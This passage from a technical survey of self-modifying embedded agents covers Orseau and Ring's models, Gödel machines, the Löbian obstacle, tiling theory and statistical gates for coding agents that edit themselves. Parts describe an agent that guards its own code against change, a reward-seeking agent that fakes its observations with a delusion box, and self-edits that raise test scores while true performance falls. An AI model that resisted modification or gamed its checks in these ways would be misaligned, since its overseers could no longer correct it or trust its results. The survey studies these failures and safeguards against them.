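Everitt and colleagues assume in effect that ρ gives a probability of 1 to the successor the agent selects. In the model of Orseau and Ring, ρ can be any probability distribution over successors. The robot may change without selecting a change, as it does when the old board fails, or as a side effect of ordinary work, as with the soaking. The change may also be partial, if water ruins the part of the program that controls the arm but not the part that reads the sensor. The probability that the agent stays the same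 may even be zero.

Starting with an optimal policy therefore guarantees less than it did in Theorem 16, whose proof relied on the agent always being able to keep its original policy. With the old board and no spare copy, the quick program is the better of the two, but it has a 50% chance of turning into a program that only waits, even if the agent makes no error in its choices or knowledge.

However, the standard for judging the agent stays fixed. The utility function and the weights don't have to appear anywhere in the agent, so damage to the agent cannot alter them. Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules. The initial agent is a small square of cells containing a pattern called its "heart", and utility is 1 as long as the heart survives. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may enter from outside and destroy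 the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart is expected to last longest, whether or not its cells contain anything we would recognize as a wish to survive. The heart may also drift away from its original cells, and the boundary between agent and environment may soon disappear.

### Mortality

The year before, Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* studied agents whose code the environment can read and overwrite, although an outside computer still runs it. One of these, the survival agent, has a utility of 1 whenever its code is identical to the original and 0 otherwise.

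They place this agent in an environment with two actions, 0 and 1. Action 1 is harmless. If the agent chooses action 0, the environment deletes its program for one step and then restores it. Once the agent considers this likely enough, it never chooses action 0 again. If action 0 later becomes harmless, the agent will not find out. By protecting its code, the agent also keeps its beliefs from changing, and it may miss information that would have helped it survive.

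A reward-seeking agent can end up behaving the same way. Ring and Orseau give it a "delusion box", a device that lets it replace its own observations. The agent sets the box to report the maximum reward at every step, after which it can lose reward only by losing the code that keeps the box set. Similarly, a plant robot that had fixed its sensor to read *moist* would have no more reason to care for the plant, but it would still have a strong reason to keep its board dry.

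The argument covers only the case where the environment can change the agent in one way, by turning it into a simpleton that always receives a reward of 0. It also assumes that the agent can still see the true state of the world while receiving false rewards. Ring and Orseau claim that the argument has more general significance, but they present their results as statements with supporting arguments, not theorems.

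### A memory that the environment can edit

An agent whose code is safe may still have an unreliable memory. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) describes agents that record every action and observation in a memory the environment can alter.

A deterministic agent can check such a record, because it can work out what it would have done after each observation. If the plant robot always waters after a reading of *dry* and its record shows that it waited, something has changed the record. But this check does not catch every change. Suppose the environment lets the record grow by ten entries, deletes the last five, changes the final remaining observation, and repeats this. Each action in the record still follows from the observations before it. After 1,000 steps, the environment has tampered with the record 100 times, and the robot has a consistent memory of about 500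 steps.

A reliable clock would show the robot that half of its past was missing, but Orseau and Ring argue that a clock would not be enough to protect agents that seek reward or accurate predictions from deception. Their behaviour can become predictable, which lets the environment fabricate whole histories of the right length. An agent that seeks knowledge is harder to deceive because nobody can consistently predict its actions, and Orseau and Ring argue that the environment can therefore fool it only a finite number of times.

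Memory tampering can also make deterministic behaviour useless. In another example, the environment restores the same memory before each action and gives a reward only if the agent acts differently from the way it acted at the second step. A deterministic agent does the same thing every time and never receives a reward. An agent that chooses at random between two actions is rewarded half the time. (The paper gives the random agent's average reward as one divided by the number of actions. It should be one minus that fraction, which is the same only when there are two actions.)

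The most important case for self-modifying agents is one that Orseau and Ring leave open, in which the environment can alter both the agent's code and its memory. The agent could not then check its record of past actions by working out what it would have done, because it might have been running a different program at the time.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) suggests a partial remedy in which the agent keeps cryptographic keys in a small secure memory and uses them to detect changes to the rest of its memory. This only works if the environment cannot read or write the secure part, so the agent cannot be fully embedded in its environment.

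### Objections to the model

Demski and Garrabrant object that Orseau and Ring's measure relies on a designer outside the world. To find π*, someone has to compare every possible first program. If programs can be up to 1,000 bits long, there are more than 10³⁰¹ of them, so nobody inside the world could make the comparison.

Orseau and Ring note that programmers are part of the environment, so the agent ultimately results from the environment's initial conditions. But this doesn't answer the objection, because the definition still selects π₁ by an unlimited search that no real programmer could carry out. The dualism now separates the designer, rather than the agent, from the environment. The objection is less serious if the formula is used only to compare agents, since V(π₁) is defined for every program, including mediocre ones that people have written.

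Hibbard raises a different problem, which is that the framework contains no method for working out the probabilities ρ. Orseau and Ring themselves admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ". Hibbard calls the framework elegant and says that it can express any way of embedding an agent and any way the agent might evolve, but concludes that, without such a method, it is not the basis of a solution for evolving agents. He instead proposes an agent that learns a model of itself from its past, so that it can estimate the value of more computing power without simulating a more powerful version of itself. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, similarly doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

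Because the model is so general, it also can't be used to predict how far an agent will drift. ρ could leave every agent as it is, or replace every agent with a program that waits. Limits on loss like those of Tětek and colleagues therefore require some restriction on ρ. In an extreme example from Orseau and Ring, for any agent there is an environment that never rewards it and always gives every other agent the maximum reward, so no agent can do as well as all others in every environment.

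The model is still useful for stating problems that the standard model leaves out. A designer who uses it has to account for damage, wear and outside interference. Because it scores each program by its results, it also assigns a value to agents that reason badly about themselves, or not at all. Orseau and Ring therefore do not have to settle how an agent should reason about its own reasoning.

### How local steps add up to any computation

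One way to make ρ more definite is to assume that the environment's laws are local, so that each small part responds only to what is nearby. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* does this with what it calls a universal-local environment. This environment has infinitely many cells, but only finitely many are in use at any time. Every cell follows the same rule, and its next state depends only on a fixed, finite group of cells. The environment must also be universal, meaning it can simulate any algorithm.

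The Game of Life meets both conditions. A cell's next state depends only on its present state and those of its eight neighbours. Its state two steps from now depends on the 5 × 5 square of cells centred on it. Its state a hundred steps from now depends on a 201 × 201 square, so nothing more than a hundred cells away can affect it by then.

It may seem surprising that such restricted steps can carry out any computation. The paper's construction starts from a Turing machine, which has a head that stands on one cell of the tape at a time. At each step, the machine rewrites the symbol under the head and moves the head to a neighbouring cell, so no more than two cells change. Suppose the tape contains 1011, which is 11 in binary, and the machine has to add 1. The head starts on the last digit and follows two rules: if the digit is 1, change it to 0 and move left; if it is 0, change it to 1 and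 stop. The tape then changes as follows:

1011 → 1010 → 1000 → 1100

The result is 12. A longer computation uses more of these small steps. A universal machine has a fixed set of rules and reads the program for any other machine from its tape, so the same local rules are enough for every algorithm. This is a stronger example of small steps adding up than the bit-flipping agent, which could reach any program only if something chose the right flips. The universal machine's rules and the initial contents of its tape determine every step.

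### Why the agent's capacity stays bounded

An agent in this environment is an automaton, a machine with a finite number of internal states. It occupies a finite group of cells, which includes input cells, output cells and internal cells. One function determines its output from its input and internal state, and another, the update function, determines its next internal state. In machine learning, the internal state corresponds to a network's parameters and the update function to its learning rule.

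The environment as a whole can carry out any computation, but the automaton cannot, because its number of internal states limits what it can compute. Suppose the plant robot's controller has ten internal cells, each either on or off, giving it 2¹⁰ = 1,024 internal states. If its input never changes, it must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps and repeat itself from then on, so on its own it cannot water the plant exactly once every 2,000 steps. However it rewrites those ten cells, it can have at most 1,024 versions.

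This limit on the reachable set holds only while the agent stays within its cells. The robot could count to 2,000 by making marks on its whiteboard, or it could build a controller with twenty cells and let that water the plant. The proof concerns a fixed group of cells and doesn't limit what the machine might build, whereas Orseau and Ring allow the agent to grow after the first step.

The model is also unusual in having no separate category for damage, or modifications the agent didn't choose. The contents of the internal cells depend only on their previous contents and on the cells around them, which count as input. Water that reaches the robot's circuits is therefore formally an input, like a reading from its sensor, but one with a bad effect on the internal state.

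*The World Is Bigger!* also proves that an agent trying to maximise interactivity does worse if it stops learning, whatever its capacity. The paper defines interactivity as how much knowing an agent's past simplifies a description of its future behaviour. To score highly, an agent must behave in complex ways that are still predictable from its past. The result does not carry over to every goal, since a robot whose only goal is to keep soil moist may do very well with a fixed habit.

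In an experiment, neural networks had to keep up their interactivity while observing nothing but their own actions. Deep linear networks managed this, and larger ones did better. The performance of standard nonlinear networks collapsed after repeated updates, even though each update was supposed to improve them. The paper suggests that these networks may have lost their ability to learn, but it notes that its training method can be unstable in deep networks.

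### Recent models and repeated self-modification

Most recent formal work on embedded agents studies what they can predict, not what they become. Wyeth and Hutter study joint AIXI, a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions and its percepts as a single sequence. They prove that in a simple environment that returns each action as the next percept, there are some sequences of actions for which the predictor never becomes reliably confident that the percept will match the action. Rescaling its probabilities to add up to 1 lets it learn this environment and every other deterministic one in the class they consider.

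The failure may never occur in practice, because Wyeth and Hutter assume that an adversary picks the sequence of actions. They do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself. Their theorems also do not apply to an agent that changes repeatedly, because nothing overwrites joint AIXI's policy.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* goes further by having its agents form beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent and the way it learns. Such an agent can in principle try to predict its own future changes. But the paper focuses on how agents can predict one another consistently. For example, an agent playing against an exact copy of itself can take its own decision to cooperate as evidence that the copy will cooperate too.

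Moser and colleagues study repeated modification in their example of a program whose test score rises while its true score falls. The true score can fall without an adversary and without the program reasoning about itself, and a later test with a longer time limit would reveal the decline. But their program is not part of an environment that could damage it or alter the test.

Results about reflective AIXI, a kind of embedded agent, might eventually extend to repeated self-modification. Reflective AIXI uses a special oracle to consider environments containing agents like itself, and Wyeth and Hutter regard it as an excellent approach to embeddedness. However, it has unlimited computing power, and an agent would have reason to improve its own code in large part because computing power is scarce. Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how reflective AIXI would treat recursive self-improvement,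 and they leave the question for further research.

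## An agent that must prove each change safe

Researchers studied recursive self-improvement well before anyone asked how reflective AIXI would treat it. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) described a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose work on self-referring sentences inspired the design and also limits what the machine can do.

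### How a Gödel machine changes itself

The machine starts with two subroutines. One deals with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs. It works from axioms (statements it may take for granted) that describe the hardware, the machine's initial program, its utility function and whatever the designers know about the environment. The searcher can extend a proof only with an axiom, an observation of the machine's own memory, or a statement that follows from earlier lines by a rule of logic, so it cannot write down an invalid proof.

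The searcher looks for a new program and a proof of a "target theorem", which states that switching to the new program at a given time has a higher expected utility than keeping the current one. When the searcher finds both, the machine switches. The new program may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

If the machine keeps its present program for now, it will go on searching and might find a better rewrite later, so the proof has to show that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber calls an accepted rewrite "globally optimal" for this reason, assuming that the axioms are consistent (they never lead to a contradiction). A better program may still exist, but the machine won't switch to it without a proof that it is better.

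The machine only needs to prove which utility is higher, not calculate either one. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine starts with a very general method that needs a long set-up phase, in an environment that rewards it for pressing a lever. A short proof can show that it should abandon the set-up and start pressing the lever.

### Why a proof at every step seems to be enough

If the plant robot's method of checking edits leaves each one with a one in a thousand chance of being harmful, the chance that all of them are harmless falls to about half after 693 edits. A valid proof from true axioms has no such error rate. If each new version is at least as good as leaving the previous one in place, a thousand edits can do no more harm than one.

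A proof requirement would also block the chain of slowly worsening policies. Each successor in the chain is slightly worse than the policy it replaces, so a robot could not prove that the successor was at least as good, even if it might otherwise accept the small loss.

The axioms might be false. If one of them states that water never reaches the circuit board, the robot can prove that pouring from above is best and then soak itself. Like the errors of knowledge that Tětek and colleagues studied, this error may be harmful, but it does not grow with each edit.

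Schmidhuber adds that a proof of a target theorem automatically covers all the later modifications that the present one affects. This is because the expected utility of a new program includes the results of whatever it later does to itself. Including these results also makes the proof harder to find, because if the new program will itself act on proofs, the old one has to prove that those future proofs will lead to good actions.

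### A default action and a checker

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, examined this difficulty with a simpler agent. The agent has a default action for every observation and a component called the suggester, which nobody fully trusts. The suggester may propose a different action, along with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as that of the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the proposed action if the proof is valid. Otherwise, it takes the default.

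The plant robot's default might be to wait, and the suggester might propose watering. Waiting won't solve any important problems, but it is unlikely to cause a disaster. An outside observer can easily see that the robot will never do worse than waiting, because it either waits or takes an action it has proved to be at least as good. This argument assumes only that whatever the robot's logical system proves is true.

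An action in this model determines both what the robot does and what state it is in afterwards, so the robot needs the same kind of proof to install a successor as it needs to water the plant. Suppose the successor has the same design and the same logical system, T. The robot then has to prove three things:

- The action really will install the successor. (The model also allows for the chance that the robot will be damaged and stop behaving like an agent at all.)
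- If the successor only ever took its own default actions, the result would be at least as good as the robot's present default.
- The successor will do at least as well as its own default actions.

The last of these looks like the outsider's argument. The successor departs from its default only when it has a proof in T that doing so is at least as good. To finish the argument, the robot only needs to prove in T that everything T proves is true.

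### Löb's theorem

A logical system, or theory, consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. The usual example is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, from which mathematicians can derive almost all of mathematics. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true.

Anyone who trusts T will accept every statement of the form "if T proves φ, then φ", where φ (phi) can be any claim. In 1955, the logician Martin Löb showed that T itself can hardly ever prove such statements. His theorem applies to any theory that includes basic arithmetic:

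If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only if it can also prove φ. For example, let φ be the claim that flooding the greenhouse is at least as good as waiting. If T can prove that its proof of this claim would be reliable, then it can also prove the claim itself.

1. Construct a sentence S that means "if T proves S, then φ". It may look suspicious for a sentence to mention itself, but Gödel showed how to do this with ordinary arithmetic.
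2. Suppose that T proves S. Checking a proof is mechanical, so T can also prove that it proves S. Together, these two results give φ, so T proves φ.
3. T is strong enough to carry out the reasoning in step 2 by itself. It therefore proves "if T proves S, then T proves φ".
4. By assumption, T also proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Joining this to step 3 gives "if T proves S, then φ".
5. But that is the sentence S, so T has now proved S. By step 2, it also proves φ.

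The same proof works for any statement φ. If T contained, for every φ, an axiom that φ is true if T proves it, T would prove that every action, including flooding the greenhouse, is at least as good as waiting. The robot's checker would then approve anything the suggester proposed.

When φ is the claim that 0 = 1, the statement "if T proves φ, then φ" means that T never proves a contradiction. Löb's theorem therefore implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

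### The Löbian obstacle

The additional axioms make T inconsistent, which makes its proofs worthless, but without them the robot cannot prove that its successor will do at least as well as the default, even if the successor is identical to the robot except for a faster processor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this problem the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling agents for self-modifying AI, and the Löbian obstacle* (2013).

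The robot can still approve some successors. If it can work out exactly what a successor will do, it can prove for itself that those actions are good, without relying on the successor's proofs. This is why Schmidhuber's machine can so easily decide to press a lever forever. The easiest successor to approve is one that no longer reasons, like the simpleton in Orseau and Ring's gambit. The obstacle arises with the successors worth building, which will prove things the robot has not yet thought of.

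Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines face the same obstacle. A Gödel machine cannot prove the consistency of another one that uses the same theory, so it cannot show that switching to it would be safe. It also has trouble proving that any rewrite is strictly better than waiting, because it cannot rule out that its theory is inconsistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the unmodified machine might later accept any program at all, including, by luck, the best possible one.

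Schmidhuber had acknowledged that his machine would miss improvements it could not prove useful. He thought this should not worry us, because if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, "then humans cannot do much either". But the designers can justify a successor that uses T, because they believe that T is sound. The robot cannot make the same argument, because T does not include the statement that T is sound.

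### A limited supply of trust

Although a theory cannot prove its own soundness, a stronger theory can prove it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss a series of theories based on this fact. T₀ is ZFC, T₁ is T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same axioms about T₁, and so on. Mathematicians commonly use an assumption slightly stronger than ZFC to show that ZFC is consistent, and the same assumption implies that all these theories are consistent.

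A robot that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ proves that the successor's proofs will be reliable. That successor can approve one that uses T₅, and so on down to T₀. The robot that uses T₀ has no weaker theory in the series to pass on, so the handovers end after seven. In general, a chain of robots that starts with Tₙ can make n handovers.

The robot cannot replenish this supply. If T₆ could prove T₇ sound, it would also have proved itself sound, since T₇ includes everything in T₆. The number of handovers is therefore limited, counting from the first version. Gandhi's oath to take only five pills sets a similar limit, but the robot cannot persuade itself to raise its limit.

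The robot that uses T₀ may water the plant just as well as the one that used T₇, and it can still prove that watering is better than waiting. It has lost only the ability to approve another reasoner on these grounds. In the chain of policies, by contrast, each handover brought the robot closer to the day it would stop watering.

A robot that starts with more levels can modify itself more times before they run out. One that starts with T₃₆₅₀ could replace itself every day for ten years, while one that starts with a million levels but edits itself every second would use them up in less than twelve days. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, staying the same also counts as choosing a successor, so a robot that uses T₇ cannot use this argument to justify keeping T₇. They do not find the solution satisfactory. It makes each version's theory weaker than the one before, though the difference would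 probably never matter for looking after a plant.

### The procrastination paradox

The robot could avoid this problem if every version trusted the next one without using anything up, but too much trust causes a different failure, which Fallenstein and Soares illustrate with the example of a button.

Suppose the robot's only goal is for someone to press a certain button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it will be in the same situation at the next step, with the same program. Its default action is to press.

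When the robot considers waiting, it knows that its next version will either press the button or have a proof that not pressing is just as good. Such a proof would show that the button will get pressed later. The robot concludes that the button will get pressed either way and that waiting does no harm, so it waits. Every later version is in the same position and reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

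Each version leaves the button for the next one to press, and no version ever has to press it. The reasoning would be correct if there were a deadline. If the button stopped working after step 100, the version at step 100 could not leave it to a successor and would press it, so all the earlier versions would have been right to wait. Gandhi's foresight fails for the same reason when there is no last pill.

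The descending theories themselves impose a deadline. A robot that starts with T₇ can approve waiting and hand over to a successor that uses T₆, and this can continue for seven steps. The successor that uses T₀ cannot approve waiting, so it takes its default action and presses the button at the eighth step. A robot that uses plain ZFC throughout cannot approve waiting even once, so it presses immediately. Fallenstein and Soares therefore see the Löbian obstacle as how ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. The robot's inability to trust a successor stops it from making safe changes, but also from putting off its job forever.

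### Endless series of theories

An agent might get around Löb's theorem if each version of it used the next theory in an endless series, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, where each theory proves that the next is sound. (These are not the same theories as before, and the numbers now go up with each handover.) No theory has to prove its own soundness directly, and every version of the robot can approve a successor.

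*The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that rules this out, at least for anyone who wants true conclusions. They proved that the theories in any such series have only "nonstandard models", meaning the theories can be true only of number systems that contain extra numbers nobody could reach by counting up from 0.

A robot with such a series of theories could prove that someone will press the button at some numbered step, even though nobody presses it at any step that will ever arrive. The theories may be consistent, but they are wrong about what will actually happen.

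The robot's successive theories also differ less than they appear to. T₀ proves that T₁ is sound, so if T₁ proves a statement, T₀ can verify that proof and conclude that the statement is true. T₀ therefore already proves everything that T₁ proves and, by the same reasoning, everything that T₂ and later theories prove.

### Trusting only claims that could be caught out

Fallenstein found a more useful series of theories by limiting what each one proves about the next. All the theories are sound, and each proves that the next is reliable about claims that something holds at every step, where a computer could check any single step. "The robot never floods the greenhouse" is such a claim. If it is false, a finite calculation would reveal the first step at which the robot floods the greenhouse.

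"Someone will eventually press the button" does not have this form. Even if it is false, checking the first million steps will not refute it, because those steps can't rule out a later press. A robot that uses Fallenstein's series therefore can't rely on its successor's proof that the button will get pressed, and the argument for waiting fails. But the robot can still justify an unlimited number of handovers if it only needs to trust its successors about claims of the permitted form.

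Fallenstein and Soares show that a comparison of expected utilities can take this form if the agent discounts the future. To check the claim that a new program is at least as good as its present one, the robot calculates what the new program earns up to some step, assuming the maximum score from then on, and what the present program earns up to some step, assuming zero from then on. The claim is false if and only if the new program still scores lower for some pair of steps.

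For example, with γ = 0.9, the program that always waters is worth 9, and the one that waits at random in a tenth of its steps is worth 8.3. After 25 steps, the generous estimate for the worse program is 8.42 and the harsh estimate for the better one is 8.35, so the robot can't yet tell which program is better. After 26 steps, the generous estimate has fallen to 8.41 and the harsh one has risen to 8.42, which refutes the claim that the worse program is at least as good.

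Discounting also gives the robot a direct reason to press the button. With γ = 0.9, pressing is worth 1 now and 0.9 at the next step, so waiting is no longer as good. The solution therefore excludes goals for which delay doesn't matter, and it requires utilities that a computer can calculate. Fallenstein and Soares only outline the proof, and they consider a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

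### Tiling without proof

An agent design tiles if an agent with that design approves successors of the same design. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that for agents that rely on logic, this means being able to prove that whatever later agents conclude will be true. Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that any such agent tiles. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch results of this kind. In their terms, an agent trusts another version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version when given the chance.

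Many ordinary decision rules fail this test. Demski and colleagues discuss counterfactual mugging, a puzzle in which Omega, a perfect predictor of the agent, flips a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, being an agent that pays is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. But once the coin has landed on heads, paying is a pure loss, so an agent that chooses by its current beliefs refuses. If such an agent could edit itself before the flip, it would make itself one that pays.

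Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, avoids this conflict. An updateless agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. It already pays on heads, so the puzzle gives it no reason to modify itself.

In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers a policy of modifying itself if the environment responds only to outward behaviour, a condition they call fairness. In their example, a robot that rewires itself with a soldering iron gets the same results as one that pretends to do so and then behaves as if it had. Fairness plays much the same role as modification-independence in Theorem 16 of Everitt and colleagues. Without some such condition, the environment could punish agents for staying the same.

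They do not find this result very satisfying, because a single calculation settles every choice in advance and no version of the agent has to trust another. The result therefore falls short of what they call the Vingean Principle, which they take from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. The principle is that a theory of trust must allow for the possibility that an agent cannot predict its successor's actions, so trust has to come from more abstract reasoning about what the successor is like.

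### Trusting a choice before knowing what it is

Demski and colleagues therefore turn to an updateless agent that makes each choice separately. This agent may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks it to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, and asks again, telling it that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its other choice is red, it expects $4 from pressing red and only $2 from pressing green, so it presses red. It does the same whenever it puts that chance above two-thirds. Because pressing green both times would earn more, such an agent has a reason to rewrite itself.

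Their main theorem assumes that no such problems arise and shows that the agent does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action. The agent knows that its later choices will come from the same decision rule, but it doesn't need to know what those choices will be. This comes closer to satisfying the Vingean Principle than the result about whole policies does.

However, the theorem requires the agent to know a great deal about itself. The agent's estimate of how well its later choice will turn out must be at least as high as it would be if the agent already knew the best choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and they concede that this requirement almost violates the principle. The proof also requires the agent to have beliefs about its own beliefs, which they suggest treating more carefully with a system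 for self-referential probabilities.

The restrictions on editing matter even more for long series of changes. Each modification can change the agent's response to only one observation, cannot force further modifications, and must be certain to work. These conditions rule out both the chain of policies and the damage that Orseau and Ring's model allows. Demski and colleagues expect that they can relax the limits on editing considerably, but not remove them.

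They also want to extend the results to agents that have not yet worked out all the consequences of what they know. A natural starting point is logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before proving or disproving them. But an updateless agent relies on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. So the agent might carry out commitments that it would have made only because it had not yet had time to think.

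The agent therefore needs to use what it learns later, except when it has a good reason not to. Suppose Omega's coin has an unknown bias, and Omega lets the agent watch some practice flips. If Omega's payment depends on what the agent would do after seeing those same flips, the agent should learn from them and pay only if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega averages over all the flips the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay as before. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat its own calculations similarly. They conjecture conditions that would achieve this but have no theorem yet.

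### Do real agents need proof?

One objection to this work is that a useful agent would not wait for proofs. Schmidhuber's initial searcher gives each method of finding proofs a share of its time that shrinks exponentially with the method's length. If the method that works is 40 bits long, the search may take about a trillion (2⁴⁰) times as long as running that method alone. The machine might later speed up its searcher, but it would first have to find a proof that the change was worthwhile.

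Fallenstein and Soares agree that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they defend it for reasoning about source code. They expect self-improving systems to use some form of it when they need to be very sure how a future version will behave. A long series of edits could require such confidence. If an agent makes a billion edits and can accept a one per cent chance that at least one will be disastrous, the chance for each edit must be about one in a hundred billion. An agent could not establish that by running trials. But an agent that needs only a few dozen edits could accept much weaker evidence for each.

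Their other reply is that the difficulty lies in trusting a reasoner one cannot predict, whatever form the reasoning takes. This problem is called Vingean reflection. An agent that relies on probabilities or experience instead of proof still has to decide how far to act on the judgement of a successor that knows more than it does. The argument for not pressing the button requires only that the agent trust the next version enough. Fallenstein found that the argument also applies, in almost the same form, to a system that Paul Christiano and colleagues had designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle by using probabilities.

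The reply is convincing about trust in general, but it does not show that every agent faces the Löbian obstacle, because that obstacle depends on Löb's theorem and therefore on proof. An agent that can be slightly unsure of its successors may also avoid the procrastination paradox. Suppose the robot thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that none of its later versions will press the button. Waiting is then worth 0.999 and pressing now is worth 1, so it presses. The same doubt would discourage it from making any edit whose expected benefit was smaller than the risk, which seems an acceptable drawback.

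The robot would still need some way to decide how much doubt is appropriate, and it could not learn this entirely from experience. Demski and colleagues note that an agent cannot learn how good a permanent change to itself is, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

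## Coding agents that test each change to themselves

Software developers test changes to a program and rarely prove that they are improvements. The self-modifying agents that researchers have built work the same way. Most are coding agents, programs that use a language model to write and run code, and they can edit their own code like any other code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that proof is impractical for such agents. Even an extra tool may not help a coding agent, for example, because a testing tool designed for one set-up may confuse the agent in another. Whether the tool helps depends on how the language model responds to it, which is easiest to find out by trying it.

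However, tests can give wrong answers, and an agent that edits itself hundreds of times has hundreds of chances to be misled.

### How testing errors add up

Suppose the plant robot tests every proposed edit, and a harmful edit has a 5 per cent chance of passing. If the robot tries 20 harmful edits and the results are independent, the chance that it rejects all of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64 per cent. With 100 harmful edits, the chance that at least one passes is over 99 per cent.

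Many systems use a much weaker test, a greedy gate, which accepts an edit whenever the new version scores higher than the old one. Suppose the current version solves 50 per cent of all tasks and an edit would reduce this to 48 per cent. If each version attempts its own random sample of 100 tasks, the edited version will score higher about 36 per cent of the time. An edit with no effect will pass about 47 per cent of the time.

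Using the same tasks for every test may also lead the agent to make edits that suit those particular tasks, because it sees the results before it proposes its next edit. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, found that on benchmarks for answering questions and writing programs, an average of 45.59 per cent of the updates accepted by a greedy gate were inferior.

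### An error budget for all edits

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test and limit the risk over the whole series of edits. The designers choose a number δ, the largest acceptable chance that the agent will ever adopt an edit that isn't an improvement. Each test uses up part of this budget. For example, the k-th test can have an error rate of

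δ/[k(k+1)].

With δ = 0.05, the error rate is 0.025 for the first test, 0.0083 for the second and 0.00012 for the twentieth. Since 1/[k(k+1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), most of the terms cancel when we add these rates, and the first n rates sum to δ × [1 − 1/(n+1)], which is always less than δ.

The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their individual chances, whether or not they are independent. The chance that one of the 20 harmful edits passes is therefore at most 4.8 per cent instead of 64 per cent, and it stays below 5 per cent however many more edits the robot tries. Like Gandhi's oath, the budget limits the total since the first version.

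Failed tests also count against the budget. Otherwise, the agent could retest a bad edit until it passed. The agent must not be able to alter the test or the record of how much of the budget it has used, so Wu and colleagues put both in a protected part of the system.

In a demonstration, Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier and had a program try further training with different settings. The program picked the version that did best on one set of images, then tested it on 25,000 random draws from another set. Only the new version was right on 3,941 draws, and only the current one was right on 954. Chance would almost never produce such a large difference, so the program adopted the new version and started the next round from it. The next candidate also did better on the first set of images, by 0.4 percentage points. But on the fresh draws, only the candidate was right 401 times and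 only the current version was right 405 times, so the program rejected the candidate.

On another set of unused images, the original version was right 65.36 per cent of the time, the adopted version 77.35 per cent and the rejected version 77.39 per cent. The rejected version was therefore probably no worse than the adopted one, which it would have replaced, but the program had too little evidence that it was better.

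### What the budget costs

As the budget is used up, the agent needs stronger evidence for each edit and rejects more good ones. Wu and colleagues calculated this effect for an edit with a modest real benefit and a test limited to 512 observations. With an error rate of 5 per cent, the test accepts the edit 28.7 per cent of the time. At the much lower error rate for the tenth test, it accepts the edit only 4.6 per cent of the time, and no test with that error rate and the same amount of data could accept it more than 14.6 per cent of the time.

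They also simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each, in which a program adjusted the settings of a numerical integration method. When the program relied on a quick check of eight pairs of results, it adopted at least one edit that was no improvement in 76.5 per cent of runs. With the error budget, it never adopted such an edit, but it needed about nine times as many evaluations. A separate 5 per cent test for each edit also prevented all such mistakes, needed slightly fewer evaluations than the error budget and gave a slightly better final result.

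The separate tests did so well because only an edit on the borderline between useless and useful has the full 5 per cent chance of passing. Clearly harmful edits pass much less often. In another set of simulations, 3.35 to 3.95 per cent of runs with separate tests had at least one mistake, compared with 0.15 to 0.20 per cent of runs with the budget, but nearly all of the difference came from edits that had no effect. The runs with the budget also ended with lower scores, because the program missed more improvements. The 64 per cent figure is therefore a worst case, and an agent whose bad edits mostly have no effect or are clearly harmful may gain little from a strict budget.

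An error budget can also stop an agent from improving. Wu and colleagues prove that if the strength of evidence from a single test has a fixed limit, the agent will almost surely accept only a finite number of edits. The robot that started with the theory T₇ was similarly limited to seven handovers. An agent with an error budget may be able to continue by collecting more evidence for each edit, but if it starts a new budget, the original guarantee no longer holds.

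### Limiting the share of bad edits

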